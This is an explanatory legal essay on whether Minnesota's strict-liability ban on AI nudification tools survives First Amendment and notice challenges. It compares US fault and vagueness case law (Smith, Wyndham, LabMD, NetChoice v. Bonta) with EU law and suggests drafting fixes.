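In MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar joining the University of Minnesota, called the ban "basically strict liability." He also asked whether it would have a chilling effect, in which a company withdraws lawful functions too because it can't risk the penalty. xAI told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota.

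Kosseff thinks xAI has strong arguments, above all that the ban applies even when the person in the picture has consented. But he thinks Minnesota has a better case than California had for its law against deceptive election deepfakes, because California's law restricted political speech. A court blocked much of that law in 2025. Kosseff expects courts to take several years to settle whether the rights that matter when someone uses AI belong to the company, the person who typed the request, or the people who receive the result. He guesses it will be some combination of all three. In November, Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, described the appeal as a chance to clarify some of the First Amendment's limits on regulating AI. The appeal may settle, among other questions, what state of mind a company must have before a state can hold it liable.

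The Supreme Court has required some degree of fault before the law can impose liability for several kinds of speech. In *Smith v. California* (1959), it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking an obscene book even if they didn't know what was in it. A bookseller under that rule would sell only the books he had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books too. In 1974 the Court held that states can't impose liability for defamation without fault. In 2023 it held that prosecuting someone for a threat requires at least recklessness, meaning the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat.

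The table applies four possible requirements to a provider whose image generator makes a nude picture of a real person.

| What the state must prove | A well-tested filter fails once | The provider ran no tests and never noticed the gap | The provider ignored reports of the gap for three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the service made the picture | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Negligence: a careful provider would have prevented it | Not liable | Liable | Liable |
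| Recklessness: the provider disregarded a substantial risk it knew about | Not liable | Liable only if it knew of the risk in some other way | Liable |
| Knowledge of the particular picture | Not liable | Not liable | Liable only for pictures it knew about |

A knowledge requirement would largely turn a duty to prevent pictures back into a duty to remove them, because a provider rarely knows about a picture before it exists. Texas has roughly this kind of law. According to Fortune (2026), the owner of a website or app is liable if it knew that the person pictured hadn't consented, or if it fails to take the picture down promptly after learning of it.

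Negligence seems the most suitable requirement for a safety-by-design duty. An image generator resembles the bookshop in that no employee can look at every picture. But the provider's own computers make the pictures, and software can check each one before delivery, which no bookseller in 1959 could do with his stock. It therefore seems reasonable to expect the provider to look for problems.

Minnesota's reply on fault is the weakest part of its case. The state argues that xAI clearly knows how to identify and count illegal uses and still failed to stop them. Even if that is true, it only shows that xAI was at fault. The law doesn't require fault, so a competitor that had done everything possible would be liable too. The state has a better answer to the chilling effect, because xAI admits it can switch off the editing feature selectively, which would let users keep Grok's other functions.

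Minnesota also argues that xAI has no speech of its own to protect. In its view, the users create the pictures, and xAI can't defend their rights in court because it forbids them to make these pictures. If judges accept this and treat the generator simply as a product, strict liability becomes much easier to defend. A federal court in Florida moved in that direction in 2025, when it let a product liability claim against Character.AI proceed.

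### When general words give enough notice

Replacing strict liability with a duty to take "reasonable precautions" avoids holding companies liable when they are not at fault, but it may not give them enough notice of what counts as reasonable. American courts have dealt with this notice problem mostly in data security cases.

Hackers broke into the computers of the hotel company Wyndham three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole the payment details of more than 619,000 customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Wyndham under a statute that bans "unfair" business practices but doesn't mention computers. Wyndham objected that nobody had told it what security the law required.

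In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), the Third Circuit rejected Wyndham's argument that it lacked fair notice of what security the law required. The statute lets the agency treat a practice as unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that no benefits outweigh. The court thought this test required Wyndham to compare the likely harm with the cost of better security, much like Learned Hand's negligence formula. It admitted that some cases would be borderline but held that companies are not entitled to a law without them. Wyndham's case was not close. According to the FTC, the company had no firewalls at critical points and let some hotels keep default passwords, and the second break-in should have been a warning. The agency had also published a security guide for businesses in 2007.

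LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, lost control of a file on 9,300 patients after an employee installed a music-sharing program on a work computer. The FTC ordered the laboratory to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit assumed that LabMD's poor security had been unfair under the statute but still refused to enforce the order.

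The judges imagined the FTC later accusing LabMD of disobeying the order. The agency's expert would testify that a reasonable programme includes a certain measure, the laboratory's expert would disagree, and nothing in the order would help the judge decide between them. Siding with the agency's expert would mean adding a requirement to the order afterwards and punishing the laboratory for having already broken it.

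The same words can therefore be acceptable in a statute and unenforceable in an order. A legislature writes for thousands of companies whose circumstances it can't know, and courts work out the meaning case by case. An agency writes an order for one company after investigating it, so it can name the missing safeguard. A company that disobeys an order also risks contempt of court or daily fines, so a judge must be able to tell from the order itself whether the company obeyed. The FTC has since written more specific orders, with requirements such as staff training, access controls and encryption.

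Some of the states suing OpenAI want a court to order it to stop developing self-improving models unless it can demonstrate alignment with human values. Such an order would be even vaguer than the one in LabMD, because experts disagree more about alignment than about network security. The Eleventh Circuit's LabMD decision binds only federal courts in three states, but other judges may find its reasoning persuasive.

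*Wyndham* is also weaker support for vague AI laws than it looks, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for its first unfair practice. It obtains an order that gives the company specific instructions, and the company then faces fines if it breaks that order. Minnesota and the EU, by contrast, can impose large penalties the first time a company breaches the general wording of their laws.

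### When the harm itself is vague

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 covers online services that children are likely to use. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, challenged the Act, and the case has reached the Ninth Circuit twice. On 12 March 2026, in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, the court kept part of an injunction against the Act and lifted the rest.

Judges found two sets of rules likely to be too vague. One restricts how companies use children's data, and the other bans "dark patterns", which are designs that manipulate users. Privacy World (2026) quotes the data rules as forbidding any use that a company "knows, or has reason to know, is materially detrimental" to a child's health or well-being. The same rules allow some profiling if it is in children's best interest.

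The phrase "knows, or has reason to know" is a fault element, but it didn't make the rule clear enough to enforce. A company can't know that it is causing material detriment to well-being if nobody has said what that includes. A chatbot that encourages a shy 13-year-old to practise conversation might give one child confidence and make another more isolated. This problem didn't arise in Wyndham, because everyone agrees that the theft of card details is harmful.

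NetChoice did less well against the rest of the Act. It had not met the demanding standard for a facial challenge to the definition of covered services or the rule on estimating users' ages, according to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026). Minnesota also cites the decision for the point that a company challenging a whole law must produce evidence about the law's full range of applications.

In an earlier ruling in the case, in 2024, the Ninth Circuit held that the Act probably violated the First Amendment by making companies assess and reduce the risk that children would see harmful material online. In the court's view, this made the companies censors for the state. A duty can therefore be open to challenge even if it only requires an assessment. A duty to assess the risk of a defined and unlawful output, such as a sexual picture of a child, would be easier to defend than one covering anything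 "harmful".

The case is now back in the district court. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, says it is unclear whether NetChoice will renew its challenge, and notes that the state agreed to suspend enforcement the last time it did. The Act may therefore remain unenforced for some time. The privacy group EPIC argues that California could delete the vague words and keep the substance of the rules, and that newer design codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina already avoid those words. Johnson (2026), who filed a brief on California's side, also treats the decision as a guide for legislators in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*.

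### Legal certainty in the EU

European courts have long accepted open-ended terms backed by large fines. EU competition law forbids the "abuse" of a dominant position, gives only examples of what counts as abuse, and allows fines of up to 10% of turnover.

The courts expect businesses to take legal advice. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, considered the conviction of a supermarket manager for selling products such as vitamin C that French law reserved for pharmacies. The definition of a medicine was unclear in borderline cases, but the court held that a professional trader could have learned from a lawyer that he ran a real risk of prosecution. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly about AC-Treuhand, a consultancy fined for organising cartel meetings even though it didn't sell the products concerned and the treaty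 didn't mention consultants.

The EU's nudification ban would probably survive a challenge under this approach. "Reasonable and adequate" safeguards is no vaguer than "abuse", and AI providers can afford lawyers more easily than a supermarket manager can. The reasoning is less convincing for a three-person company, or when even lawyers don't know whether safeguards are adequate because nobody has set an acceptable failure rate.

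EU law also gives some protection against punishment without fault. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court of Justice held that authorities may fine a company under the General Data Protection Regulation only for an intentional or negligent infringement. A company can be fined even if it did not realise it was breaking the law, as long as it could not have been unaware of what it was doing. The court relied partly on the regulation's list of factors for setting a fine, which includes intention and negligence. The AI Act has a similar list, so judges may well read it the same way.

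EU law limits overbroad duties by requiring them to be proportionate, which is why the copyright rule on uploads needed safeguards for lawful speech. A safety-by-design duty that forced providers to block large amounts of lawful material would face the same test.

### What guidance can and cannot cure

Guidance reduces uncertainty about what a duty requires. The FTC's guide helped show that Wyndham had notice, and the European Commission's guidelines on the nudification ban will make it harder for providers to plead ignorance. Guidelines also restrict the authority that writes them. The Court of Justice has held that the Commission can't depart from its own guidelines on fines in a particular case without giving good reasons.

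But guidance can't extend an offence. If the Commission's final guidelines in 2027 describe a practice that the article's words don't cover, a provider that engaged in that practice in December 2026 has not broken the ban. The guidelines also don't bind the courts, which can read the article more strictly or more leniently.

In the United States, guidance also can't save an overbroad statute. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the government defended a broad law against depictions of animal cruelty by promising to prosecute only extreme cases. The Supreme Court refused to uphold the law based on that promise. If Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison promised never to sue over bikini pictures that people make of themselves, that would not narrow the state's ban, since his successor could drop the promise. The state's supreme court could narrow the ban with a binding interpretation, and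 the legislature could amend it.

### Drafting within the limits

Minnesota could remove most of xAI's objections with a few amendments. It could replace the definition of harm borrowed from sexual-assault law with a narrower list that leaves out anything ordinary swimwear shows, and add exceptions for consent, medical use and obvious satire. The EU's ban already deals with consent, medical images and swimwear, and Minnesota would lose very little protection by copying it.

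The fault element needs more thought. The legislature could keep strict liability for apps made to undress people, where a company can avoid liability by not selling the app, and make general-purpose providers liable only if they failed to take reasonable precautions against pictures they knew about or should have foreseen. This fault requirement would also help with notice. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a case about selling drug paraphernalia, the Supreme Court said that requiring knowledge or intent can make a vague law less objectionable because it protects people who break the law by accident. As the California case shows, such a requirement only works if the law also defines the harm. The drawback is that some victims would have no claim against a careful provider whose filter failed.

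A legislature that adds "reasonable precautions" should also give companies a way to find out in advance what is enough. It could have the attorney general publish a code and make compliance with it a defence, as Parliament did with Ofcom's codes. It could also let a company with an unusual product ask for a ruling on its own safeguards. The AI Act's regulatory sandboxes offer a limited version of this. Companies develop systems under an authority's supervision and avoid fines under the Act if they follow the authority's guidance in good faith. A ruling on safeguards should expire after a few months, because users may learn to get past a filter that was adequate when the authority approved it.
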